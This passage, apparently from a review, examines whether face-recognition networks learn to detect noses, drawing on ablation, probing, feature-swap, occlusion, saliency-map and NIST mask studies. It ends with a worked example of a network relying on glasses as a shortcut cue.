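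Researchers who silence a candidate nose unit should measure the damage person by person, because a unit for an unusual kind of nose could be important for recognising a few people and hardly affect the average. Removing the 20 ski-resort units changed overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so by that measure alone they would seem to do nothing. Parde and colleagues likewise measured identification over everyone in their test when they deleted units from a face network.

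Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scenes matched recognisable concepts better than units important to one scene or none. This fits the earlier argument that a network has less to learn if many identities share one feature. But detecting snow helps to predict the label because only some scenes contain it, whereas every face has a nose. The scene results are therefore more direct evidence for features that detect kinds of nose than for a general nose detector.

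Having hundreds of scene labels may also have helped, since they already divide pictures in ways that depend on objects. Bau and colleagues checked this with generators, networks that learn without labels to turn random numbers into pictures resembling the training photographs. In a generator trained on kitchens, one layer had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. In another, trained on pictures of churches, removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the area covered by trees, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. These units help to draw trees rather than detect them, but they too formed without tree labels.

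### Three explanations for an unrequested skill

When a network has a skill that isn't part of its training objective, the skill may help with the trained task, as snow units do in the scene classifier. Alternatively, it may be a by-product of features that the network learned for another purpose. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) describes a plausible case, in which a network was trained only to predict activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Its features identified faces better than those of a network trained on a visual task. The loss measured only the error in predicting brain activity, so telling people apart could not itself lower it.

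The remaining possibility is that the skill did not require training specific to it. Most images contain edges, textures and corners, so a network trained on any of them will learn features useful for faces. Some of the skill may also come from the architecture, because even before training, convolution compares neighbouring pixels and pooling reduces the effect of small shifts.

Different controls test these explanations:

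| Explanation | Untrained network of the same design | Network trained on unrelated images | Trained task after removing the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the trained task | Usually weaker at the skill | Usually weaker at the skill | Gets worse |
| By-product of other useful features | Weaker | Weaker | Barely changes |
| General image features | Weaker | About as good | May or may not change |
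| Architecture | About as good | About as good | May or may not change |

The comparisons in the two middle columns test where a skill comes from, and removing the skill tests whether the network uses it. The origin and the use of a skill can vary independently, since a network may well use a feature it would have had anyway. The removal also has to leave other features intact, which is difficult if the same units serve several purposes. Each comparison needs several networks trained from different random starting weights. Reviewers of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a study of a network trained without faces, objected that it used only one network of each type, although small changes in the starting weights can have a large effect on what a network learns.

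### Faces in networks trained on bodies

Networks trained to identify people from whole-body photographs offer another parallel, since a face is part of a person roughly as a nose is part of a face. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) trained four such networks on about 1.97 million images of 4,788 people from nine collections. Two were transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information between them, and two were convolutional. All four learned from triplets of photographs, with a loss like FaceNet's, and none was trained separately on faces.

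The researchers first put a black box over every face that a detector could find and compared the networks' accuracy with and without the boxes. They used two collections, HumanID and PRCC, in which people change their clothes, so the networks could not simply match outfits. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a network rates two photographs of the same person as more similar than two photographs of different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On unedited photographs, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.80 for HumanID and between 0.89 and 0.94 for PRCC.

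Covering the face with a box reduced accuracy for all four networks on most measures, and more on HumanID than on PRCC, although BIDDS, a transformer, got worse on only one of the four PRCC measures. This is evidence that the networks normally use something in the face region, but the box also hides part of the hair and adds a shape that real people don't have.

In the second test, the researchers gave the body networks only the cropped faces and compared their performance with that of a strong face-recognition network built on ArcFace. The body networks recognised faces to some degree in every case. On the low-quality faces from PRCC, BIDDS had a higher AUC than the face network. The researchers then used 9,164 better photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. On these, BIDDS and the other transformer both had a higher AUC than the face network, but all four body networks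 were much worse than the face network at finding a person's other photographs in a large collection.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a network with an AUC of 0.95 has to find one photograph of a person among photographs of 1,000 strangers. On average, the network will rate about 50 strangers as more similar to the person than the correct photograph. A network with a high AUC has therefore learned to tell many faces apart roughly, but a search requires much finer distinctions.

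The networks that were better at identifying bodies were also better at identifying faces, and covering the face affected them less. Metz and colleagues conclude that stronger networks use the face more effectively when it is visible and depend on it less when it isn't. The two stronger networks also received larger images (384 by 384 pixels rather than 224 by 224), which may have contributed by giving them almost three times as many pixels for the same face.

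The covering test supports the explanation that recognising faces helps to identify people. It doesn't show how much of the skill came from training on bodies, because all four networks started with weights already trained on ImageNet. Testing the same networks on faces before any training on bodies would separate the effects of the two kinds of training, but the published comparison is only with a face-trained network.

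Some of the other information in these networks probably didn't help identification. Simple classifiers could predict gender, camera angle and the photograph's source collection from the embeddings. When the researchers removed the directions along which the embeddings varied most, identification often improved. On one collection, some networks then ranked the right person first almost 90% more often. The directions with the most variation can therefore make matching worse, so a prominent nose direction in a face network would not necessarily be useful.

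### Expressions in identity networks, and identities in expression networks

A smile changes the shape of a face but not whose face it is, so a network trained to recognise identity might discard it. Schwartz, O’Nell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenging the Classical View*, with more of the necessary controls than the body study had. They trained one network on 28,709 photographs of 1,503 celebrities, labelled with identity, and another of the same design on 28,709 faces labelled with one of seven expressions. A third learned to classify 21 kinds of land from 2,100 images, and a fourth received no training. They repeated every version ten times from different random weights.

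All the networks then faced the same new photographs, which showed 70 people with seven expressions each, from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the activity in its layers, once for identity and once for expression. The classifier learned from two of the viewpoints and had to give the right answer for the third, so it could not succeed just by matching pixels. These are the results for the last layers:

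| Features given to the classifier | Expression (chance 14.3%) | Identity (chance 1.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| Network trained on land images | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Network trained on expressions | 53.4% | 20.2% |
| Network trained on identities | 44.4% | 53.8% |

The identity network encoded expression far better than the untrained network did, so the architecture alone can't explain the result. The network trained on land images was not trained on any faces, but it still gained 16.5 points over the untrained network, compared with 27.9 for the identity network. General image features could therefore explain about three-fifths of the identity network's gain, and the remaining 11 points suggest that training on identity added something.

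The evidence is much weaker for the opposite direction, that a network trained on expressions develops representations of identity. Schwartz and colleagues present the 20.2% as evidence for this, and it is well above the results for pixels and for the untrained network. But the network trained on land images reached 29.6%, with less than a tenth as many training images. These results therefore don't show that training on expressions is especially helpful for identifying people. Without the land network as a control, the two directions would have seemed equally well supported.

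Accuracy also rose from layer to layer. In the identity network, a classifier could read expression with 17.6% accuracy from the first layer and 44.4% from the last. Schwartz and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a network gradually discards whatever its task doesn't need. They hypothesise that separating identity from expression helps with both tasks. To see how this could work, suppose the measured width of a mouth is $m = a + e$, where $a$ is fixed for each person and $e$ depends on how broadly they are smiling. If the creases in the cheeks give a second measurement, $c = e$, the network can calculate $m - c = a$ and recognise the person whether or not they smile. To do this, it has to measure the smile, and a classifier can then read the expression from that measurement.

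If the hypothesis is right, the features for identity and those for expression should become more separate as the network processes the image. For each layer, the researchers found the five directions that varied most between people and the five that varied most between expressions. They then added up the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

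The total is 0 if every identity direction is at right angles to every expression direction, and 5 if both sets span the same space. It fell from layer to layer in the identity and expression networks, and also in the network trained on land images, where it stayed higher. Some of the separation therefore seems to come from general training and some from training on faces.

In the mouth example, recognizing expression would be a skill that helps the network identify people. The results in the table would be the same if it were only a by-product, because a classifier detects whether information is present, not whether the network uses it. To distinguish the two, one could remove the expression directions from the identity network and check whether it then confuses people more often when their expressions change. These networks were also small and used grey images 48 pixels wide. The identity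 network named the right celebrity in only 26.5% of new photographs.

### Faces in networks trained on objects

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*) removed faces from training more thoroughly. They took five convolutional networks trained to classify objects, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on about 25,500 photographs to tell faces from objects. All five networks were more than 97% accurate on new photographs.

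The researchers then tested two effects known from human vision. People often see faces in objects such as a socket or an arrangement of food. When shown 300 photographs of such objects, the networks classified 13% to 20% as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning pictures upside down also impairs people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of objects. In the networks, it lowered the average probability of a correct answer by 5 to 8 percentage points for faces, but did not lower it for objects. The comparison with humans is loose, because the human effect concerns recognising who someone is, while the networks only had to decide whether a picture showed a face. The last layer had also learned what counts as a face from ordinary photographs, in which most faces are upright.

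The original networks may well have seen faces during training. Zhao and colleagues relied on ImageNet's human faces being blurred, but its maintainers announced the blurring in 2021, and any network trained before then would have seen the original faces. A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers trained the five networks themselves on a smaller collection of object images. Assistants had removed all pictures of people from the collection, and in one version all pictures of animals as well.

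The effects were less consistent in the five networks trained without images of people or animals. These networks still classified objects that resemble faces as faces more often than they did ordinary objects, but the difference was 2 to 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant in two of them. They also mistook 24% to 41% of the ordinary objects for faces. Four of the five still did worse on upside-down faces.

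The third experiment is the closest to face recognition. Researchers retrained only the last layer of each network to identify 1,000 people from photographs, a task where guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Networks originally trained on ImageNet averaged 34% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 45%. Those trained on the smaller collection reached 20%, whether or not it included animals. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's greater variety.

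Retraining only the last layer amounts to training a large probe. It shows that features learned for objects contain a good deal of information about identity, and the result from the network trained on land images also suggests this. It doesn't show that the networks could recognise people before the retraining. The units near the end of the network that the researchers describe as becoming tuned to faces through retraining must have responded to faces in the same way beforehand, because the researchers recorded the inputs to the last layer and everything below that layer was frozen.

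Some preference for faces exists before any training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights of a convolutional network and recorded its last convolutional layer while it processed faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some units responded selectively to faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes similar results for units that respond to the number of items in a picture, which appear in both object-trained and random networks. According to *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, earlier work showed that a random network can support image classification and that an untrained convolutional network can repair damaged images. The architecture evidently reflects some regularities of natural images.

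Random filters produce many different patterns of response, and photographs of faces resemble one another closely, with dark eyes above a lighter nose and cheeks, so some units will respond more to faces than to a varied set of other images. A unit in a trained face network that responds to noses could have the same origin, so researchers should count how many units pass the same test in an untrained copy. If the untrained copy has about as many, they can't attribute the nose units to training on identity.

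A network can respond more strongly to faces than to other objects and still be poor at telling faces apart. In the study by Schwartz and colleagues, the last layer of the untrained network was no more useful for identifying people than the raw pixels. Architecture may give a network something like a crude face detector, but distinguishing individual faces seems to require training on images of some kind.

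### Networks trained on faces and objects together

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that a network trained on both faces and objects mostly uses different units for each, although it might have shared them if features for objects are already useful for faces. They trained the network on hundreds of thousands of photographs of more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. As Michalowski (2022) reports in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network had no information about which labels were people and which were objects, so each person was just another category, like a bicycle or a pen.

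For comparison, the researchers trained some networks only on faces and others only on objects, and each kind did poorly on the other's task. This is compatible with the 34% that Zhao and colleagues obtained from networks trained on objects, because that figure is poor only by comparison with a network trained on faces, which their study didn't include. In the study by Schwartz and colleagues, which included that comparison, training on identity gave 53.8% and training on land images gave 29.6%.

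Dobs and colleagues then identified the units in the combined network that mattered most for each task and removed them. Removing the face units damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the object units did the reverse. The second result rules out the explanation that telling people apart is harder and therefore suffers more from any disturbance. The separation appeared in the later layers, while the early layers served both tasks. The researchers also found a separation for other categories, to varying degrees.

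The network learned features for faces, as expected, because its training included recognising people as well as objects. It also kept these features in largely separate units, which its training did not require. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told Michalowski. She and Dobs think the separation is an efficient way to do both tasks, and the removal experiment supports that view to the extent that each set of units contributes mainly to one task. Researchers have since found units specialised for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained on natural images without labels, so separate labels for people and objects are not essential. Removing those units also caused selective damage.

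A combined network of this kind would be a good place to look for a general nose detector, because it has to distinguish faces from objects and from each other. Removing a candidate unit could also show which of these tasks the unit helps with. The network should start to confuse people with objects if the unit only signals that a nose is present. If the unit helps to measure the nose, the network should confuse people who differ mainly in their noses but still recognise them as people.

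## What happens when the nose is covered, swapped or moved

Researchers can change the nose in a photograph and check whether the network still recognises the person. Unlike silencing units inside a network, this doesn't require access to its internal activity, so it also works on commercial systems. The results seem to conflict. Giving people somebody else's nose barely affected recognition in one experiment, but the nose was the most useful part of the face in another. The difference probably comes mainly from what else each network was shown.

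### Swapping parts between people

Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022), in *What makes you, you?*, swapped single parts of the face between photographs. Their program finds 68 landmarks in each photograph and fits a 3D face model to them. The model covers every face with the same mesh of triangles, so each triangle on one person's nose has a counterpart on anyone else's. To swap a nose, the program copies its triangles onto the other face, stretches each one to fit, and blends the result into the surrounding skin.

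The researchers tested the edited pictures on VggFace, a network that chooses among 2,622 people. They used four photographs each of 25 men and 25 women from the network's training set, and paired each person with a randomly chosen donor. As a control, they also swapped parts between photographs of the same person. Any loss of accuracy on these control pictures must come from the editing or from differences between the photographs, such as lighting.

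| Part swapped | Same person: recognised | Different people: original person recognised | Different people: donor recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.2% | – |
| Nose | 92.7% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Mouth | 94.7% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 94.5% | 32.9% | 1.1% |
| Whole face | 96.2% | 3.7% | 37.8% |

Replacing the nose with somebody else's lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, but replacing it with the same person's nose from another photograph lowered it by 3.7, so most of the effect seems to come from imperfect editing. Noses are hard to transplant because they stick out, so their appearance changes with the angle of the head. Swapping the eyes and eyebrows lowered accuracy by 63.2 points between people but by only 1.9 points between photographs of the same person, so imperfect editing can't explain the 63.2-point drop.

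The average for noses combines two opposite results. Swapping the nose reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 86.6% when the donor was of the same gender, but raised it from 94.4% to 97.3% when the donor was of the other gender. The rise is probably due to chance, because there were only 50 people and there is no obvious reason why a stranger's nose should help. Some of the fall may also be due to chance.

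Ferrari and colleagues repeated the test with three other networks, which had to match each edited picture to one of 50 stored photographs, one for each of the 50 people. Accuracy on unedited pictures was between 85% and 90%. Swapping the nose reduced it by 3.5, 8.2 and 9.8 percentage points in the three networks, and swapping the eyes and eyebrows reduced it by 29.3, 27.8 and 22.0 points. The donor of the eyes became the best match in 12% to 27% of pictures, and the donor of the nose in at most 2.4%.

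These three networks were trained on tighter crops than VggFace, with less hair and background. After the whole inner face was swapped, they identified the donor in 66% to 87% of pictures, compared with 37.8% for VggFace. The original person's hair and head outline remained in the pictures and evidently influenced VggFace more.

The method is also a weak test of nose shape. The program stretches each triangle to fit the other face, so the new nose is about as wide and long as the old one. Blending then adjusts its colour to the surrounding skin, so the swap transfers mainly the nose's shading and fine detail. Eyebrows probably keep more of their distinguishing features, such as how dark and thick the hair is. If a network recognises people partly by the width of their noses, this experiment could fail to show it.

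### Blanking out parts of the face

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, removed features instead of exchanging them. They trained a 101-layer network on each of three sets of photographs. Each set had about 52,000 pictures of 512 people, with 30% kept for testing. The training pictures showed only complete faces. In the test pictures, the researchers set every pixel in a rectangle over a feature to zero.

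The pictures measured 112 by 112 pixels. The rectangle used for the eyes, mouth or nose covered 800 pixels, or 6.4% of the picture, and the one used for the eyebrows covered 400. The researchers also placed rectangles of the same sizes at random for comparison. Accuracy on complete faces averaged 86.5%.

| Area blanked out | Average loss of accuracy | Range over the three networks |
|---|---|---|
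| Random | 6.0 points | 5.3–6.6 |
| Nose | 14.5 points | 10.0–19.8 |
| Mouth | 20.3 points | 17.9–21.5 |
| Eyes | 30.1 points | 26.8–33.1 |
| Eyebrows | 43.0 points | 37.0–48.2 |

The order was the same in all three networks, and the eyebrows also came first when the researchers tried other architectures and loss functions. Blanking out the nose did more than twice as much damage as blanking out a random rectangle, so the networks used something in that part of the picture, although they depended on it less than on the other features.

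A blank rectangle removes information, but it also adds a dark shape that the network never saw in training, and the results for eyebrows suggest that this shape matters. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the features instead, even the strongest blur did less harm on the eyebrows than on any other feature, whereas blanking did the most harm there. Recognition seems to depend more on having something dark and roughly eyebrow-shaped in the right place than on its details. For the nose, mouth and eyes, accuracy fell steadily as the blur increased, so finer detail in those areas probably contributes to recognition.

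The researchers also blanked out features in pairs. Without the nose and mouth, accuracy fell by 34.3 percentage points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses, 34.8. Without the eyes and eyebrows, it fell by 54.5 points, much less than the sum of 73.1. Of the photographs that the networks got wrong without eyes, they also got 79% wrong without eyebrows. With all four features blank, accuracy fell to about 8.8%. That is still 44 times better than guessing among 512 people, so the rest of the picture also carries information about identity.

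Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025) found that the nose mattered most in VOIDFace, a system with a very different design. VOIDFace protects privacy by never storing a complete face. A separate program finds the facial features, cuts out six patches (two eyes, two eyebrows, the nose and the mouth), resizes each to 96 by 96 pixels and discards the rest of the photograph. Each patch has its own small network, which turns it into 512 numbers, and a final layer combines the six results into one embedding.

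The researchers trained the system on about 1.16 million mostly frontal photographs of 8,628 people, then tested how well it could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. They used three standard collections, two of which test recognition across differences in age. When they blanked out five of the six patches, keeping the nose gave the best results on all three collections. When they blanked out only one patch, performance dropped a lot without the nose, slightly without the mouth or an eyebrow, and usually not at all without an eye.

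Muhammed and colleagues attribute this to the nose changing less than the rest of the face when expression changes. That is a reasonable explanation for the single-patch experiment, but it can't explain why the nose came last in the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, because noses are just as stable in their experiment.

### How both results can be true

A network that locates the nose and measures other things from it could still do so after a swap, which leaves a nose in the picture, but not after a removal. This may explain why blanking out the nose caused a 14.5-point drop in one study and swapping it caused a 4.5-point drop in another, though the studies also used different networks and pictures. It doesn't explain the ranking in VOIDFace. Zhang and colleagues also removed the nose, and it still mattered least.

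The surrounding face is a better explanation. VggFace and the networks of Zhang and colleagues still received the forehead, cheeks, jaw and some of the hair after the nose had changed. VOIDFace discards all of these before recognition, so the nose patch contains a larger share of the remaining information. The patch may also include some of the cheeks on either side. Enlarging the patches removes most of the information about the features' sizes and the distances between them, which a network that receives the whole face can use.

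The experiments also grouped the features differently. Ferrari and colleagues replaced both eyes and both eyebrows at once. Muhammed and colleagues removed one eye at a time, so the system could still use both eyebrows and the other eye, which looks much the same. The nose has only one patch, and no other patch can substitute for it. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to remove all four patches around the eyes together.

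Suppose, as a simplified example, that each eye patch and each eyebrow patch contains 10 units of information about identity, 8 of which are also in the matching patch on the other side of the face. The nose patch contains 9 units that no other patch contains. Removing one eye then loses only 2 units and removing the nose loses 9, even though the eye patch contains more information. Removing both eyes and both eyebrows loses 24 units, 12 from each pair. The area around the eyes would therefore rank as most important in the swapping experiment, and the nose would when researchers remove one patch at a time.

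Redundancy of this kind can't explain why the nose also did best alone in VOIDFace, which compared it with a single eye or eyebrow. That result is better evidence that noses carry a lot of information about identity. It fits with Yin and colleagues' finding that specialised nose filters identified people almost as well as eye filters did. But landmark software cuts out the nose before VOIDFace processes it, and a network that only receives noses doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a nose from a mouth.

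### Changing the distances between features

Distances between features can also help identify people. Kanade's early program relied on them almost entirely, and a learned network could measure, for example, how far the mouth is from the nose. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) compared changes in spacing with changes in the features themselves.

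They started with frontal photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down, until the change was just noticeable. To change the features, they swapped in the eyes or mouth of one of two other women. Each kind of edit therefore produced a pair of pictures, such as one with a raised mouth and one with a lowered mouth. They ran 192 such pairs through two face-recognition networks and measured the difference between the two embeddings in each pair as $d = 1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is again the angle between them.

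In both networks, changing the spacing between features altered the embeddings more than swapping features did. Moving the mouth had the largest effect. The two networks' results for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.92, although their architectures were very different.

However, changing the spacing also altered the pixels more than exchanging features did. Strehle and colleagues therefore calculated $d$ for the raw pixels as well. The difference was about the same in the pixels and the embeddings when features were exchanged, but clearly larger in the embeddings when the spacing was changed. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because $d$ isn't on the same scale for pixels and embeddings. But the networks increased the differences in spacing relative to the differences in features, and that comparison doesn't require the scales to match.

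In the swapping experiment, Ferrari and colleagues fitted each transplanted part to the face that received it, so the distances between the features hardly changed. If networks identify people partly by how far the nose is from the mouth or the eyes, they could still use that information after the swap.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about noses, because the researchers moved the mouth and left the nose in place. A network could respond to a raised mouth by comparing its position with the nose, the chin, or the place where mouths usually are in an aligned photograph, and only the first comparison involves the nose. The study also measured changes in the embedding rather than mistakes in recognition, and the lighting results showed that an embedding can change in ways that don't help to identify anyone.

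Moving the nose while leaving everything else in place would be more informative. It would also test whether a candidate nose unit's response follows the nose, if researchers can record the network's internal activity.

### Which pixels contribute to a match

Another approach is to leave the photograph intact and estimate how much each part contributes to the network's output. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) did this for nine trained face networks in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, using photographs of 1,000 celebrities.

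Their method takes two photographs of the same person and calculates the cosine similarity of the embeddings. It then uses backpropagation to score each position $(i, j)$ in a chosen layer:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \max(0,\, g_{ij}^k)\, A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the output of filter $k$ at that position, and $g_{ij}^k$ is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the similarity is to that output. A position gets a high score if filters respond strongly there and those responses contribute to the match. A second program divides the photograph into 19 kinds of region, including hair, background and nose, and the researchers counted how many high-scoring pixels fell into each.

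| Region | Share of all pixels with a positive score | Share of the top 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Both eyes | 1.1–2.6% | 1.4–4.5% |
| Both eyebrows | 2.5–3.8% | 3.6–5.2% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% |
| Cheeks, forehead and other skin on the face | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |

In six of the nine networks, the nose accounted for more than 20% of the highest-scoring pixels, and in a seventh, 20.0%. No other named feature had a share close to the nose's. Across all nine networks, hair and background together made up between 15% and 25% of the pixels with a positive score, but a smaller share of the top 1%.

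A nose is much bigger than an eye, so it would have a larger share even if the scores were scattered at random. It therefore helps to compare each feature's share of all positive pixels with its share of the top 1%. In one of the ArcFace networks, the nose's share rose from 10.8% to 20.5%, a factor of 1.9, while the eyes' share rose from 1.9% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.4, so the strongest scores were more concentrated on the eyes than on the nose. In a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, the nose's share rose by a factor of 3.6 and the eyes' share by only 1.3.

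The shares also vary widely between photographs. For one celebrity, the nose accounted for 17.6% of the top pixels on average, with a range from 4.3% to 44.0%.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked their maps by blacking out the highest-scoring 1% of pixels. This lowered the average cosine similarity of matching photographs by 0.115, about a quarter of its original value of roughly 0.47. Blacking out a random 1% lowered it by 0.029. The check supports the maps as a whole, but it doesn't test the nose separately, since about half of the selected pixels were on other skin.

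The researchers used the nine convolutional layers nearest the input because later maps are too coarse to compare with facial features; one is only 3 by 3 cells. Since early layers respond mostly to edges and texture, a high score on the nose can mean that the network uses an edge or a highlight there, even if no unit represents a nose.

Maps of this kind can also differ from the results of removing a feature. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on their networks and found average scores, on a scale from 0 to 255, of 71 for the nose, 72 for the mouth, 69 for the eyes and 61 for the eyebrows. Yet blanking out the eyebrows did three times as much damage as blanking out the nose. The researchers speculate that a network can switch to other features when the nose is missing but not when the eyebrows are.

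Another possible reason is that a feature can make two photographs look alike without helping to tell people apart. Suppose the nose adds 0.20 to the similarity between two photographs of one person and 0.18 to the similarity between that person and a stranger, while the eyebrows add 0.10 and 0.02. A map based only on the matching pair will show the nose as twice as important as the eyebrows. But the eyebrows are more useful for telling the two people apart, because they widen the gap between the two similarities by 0.08, while the nose widens it by only 0.02.

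Williford, May and Byrne designed a test around this problem in *Explainable Face Recognition*. Earlier work had shown that the nose and the area around the eyes dominate nearly every comparison between two faces, which doesn't explain why a network matches a face to one person rather than another. The test therefore uses three pictures at a time: a photo to identify, another photo of the same person, and an altered version of that person in which software has redrawn one region, such as the nose, eyebrows or mouth. The only useful difference between the last two is in the redrawn region, so a good map should highlight it. The test contains 3,648 such triplets, made from photos of 95 people.

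The researchers selected altered faces by how much the change reduced a network's match score. The collection therefore includes cases in which changing only the nose lowered the score for the right person. These cases are stronger evidence that the network uses the nose than a high score on a map, because they show how the network's output changes when the nose does. But because the researchers selected the changes that worked, the collection can't show how often a different nose has this effect, or how the nose compares with the eyebrows across people in general.

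Williford and colleagues also looked for the units that most influenced the comparison. In a 101-layer network, the influential units near the input depended on small spots of the picture, those in the middle on parts of the face, and those near the embedding on the whole nose and eyes. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that the middle layers are the best place to look for a nose detector, although a map of where a unit gets its input doesn't show that it responds only to noses.

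### Masks as a test of deployed systems

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a much larger test of covered noses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluates face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. In *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms* (NISTIR 8311, July 2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. They digitally drew masks onto photographs of travellers at US borders and compared these with photographs of uncovered faces from immigration applications. The two collections contained 6.2 million images of about a million people.

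The most accurate algorithms failed to match a person with their own photograph about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% of the time with them. Many other algorithms that worked well on uncovered faces failed between 20% and 50% of the time on masked ones.

A mask hides the mouth, the chin and much of the cheeks as well as the nose, so the nose isn't responsible for the whole increase. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, the mouth contributed more than the nose to the loss when both were blank. But NIST also varied how far up the nose the masks reached, across three levels, and errors increased as the masks covered more of it. Every version hid the mouth and chin, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the nose, although a higher mask also hides more of the cheeks beside it. A mask worn low should therefore cause fewer errors than one that covers the nose.

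Some of the errors may arise before the recognition network receives the picture. Many systems align faces using the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a mask can hide three of these five points. If the software estimates their positions badly, the eyes and eyebrows will also be in the wrong place in the aligned picture. NIST also found that masks made algorithms more likely to fail to process a face. A network could therefore do badly on masked faces even if it made no use of the nose.

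The second report, *Face recognition accuracy with face masks using post-COVID-19 algorithms* (NISTIR 8331, November 2020), added 65 algorithms submitted after the pandemic began. Some developers had reduced their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms now failed between 2.4% and 5% of the time. Masks that covered more of the face still tended to produce more errors.

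The improvement suggests that these systems did not need to rely heavily on the lower face. Developers could find ways to recognise many of the same people from the eyes, eyebrows and forehead. One plausible way is to train on covered faces, which also helped the smaller of the two networks that Yin and colleagues tested. But NIST runs each algorithm as a sealed program, so its results don't show whether the improvement came from a change in training, better alignment or a separate procedure for masked faces.

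For the same reason, the mask tests can show that the area around the nose matters, but not that any algorithm contains a nose detector. Covering the nose would worsen the results of both a network that finds and measures the nose and one that reads the brightness of a few pixels in the middle of an aligned picture.

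## When the network learns a cue its designers did not intend

A network trained to identify people may rely on glasses, hairstyle or background as easily as on the nose. The loss falls whenever a cue helps predict the label in the training photographs, whether or not the cue is part of the face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that hair and background contributed to matches in all nine networks they examined. Such a cue can work well in training but fail when the person gets a haircut or takes off their glasses.

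### A worked example with glasses and noses

Suppose again that a network has to tell two people apart, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, and that each appears in half of the photographs. Nose width, $x_1$, agrees with $y$ in 90% of photographs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The other input, $x_2$, now represents glasses instead of lighting. It is +1 if the person is wearing them and −1 if not. One person nearly always wears glasses and the other rarely does, so $x_2$ agrees with $y$ in 95% of photographs, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Wearing glasses doesn't affect the nose measurement for either person, but the two inputs still have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ because both depend on who is in the picture.

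The output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the network names the first person if it is positive and the second if it is negative. The mean squared error is lowest when

$$w_1 + 0.72\,w_2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.72\,w_1 + w_2 = 0.9$$

The solution is $w_1 \approx 0.32$ and $w_2 \approx 0.67$. Since glasses have the larger weight, they determine the network's answer whenever the two cues disagree. In the table, a positive number in the third column means the network identifies the right person.

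| Nose width | Glasses | Output times $y$ | Share of training photographs | Share once glasses are unrelated to identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.99 | 85.5% | 45% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.36 | 9.5% | 5% |
| Right | Wrong | −0.36 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.99 | 0.5% | 5% |

The network is right 95% of the time in training. If both people then start wearing glasses at random, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A network that used only the nose would have stayed at 90%. But its training loss would have been 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the network that uses both cues, so gradient descent moves towards the weights that fail later. The softmax loss also favours using both cues, because its best weights are proportional to the log-odds of each cue, about 2.2 for the nose ($\ln 9$) and 2.9 for glasses ($\ln 19$).

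The nose feature is still in the network, and a probe could find it. Silencing it would raise the training loss from 0.07 to 0.12 but wouldn't change any answers, since the glasses already determine them all. Researchers who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on noses.

The network also learns to detect glasses sooner, because their correlation with identity is higher. Once it makes full use of them, the correlation between nose width and the remaining error is only $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.72 = 0.152$, so a nose unit that is still tiny by then will grow slowly.

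If glasses were unrelated to identity in more than a ninth of the training photographs, their correlation with $y$ would drop below 0.8, and the network would answer according to the nose instead. Large face collections often show the same person with and without glasses, so real face networks probably rely on glasses less than this one does. When glasses do predict the label, networks learn to detect them, as the gender classifiers of Teotia and colleagues did.

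### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

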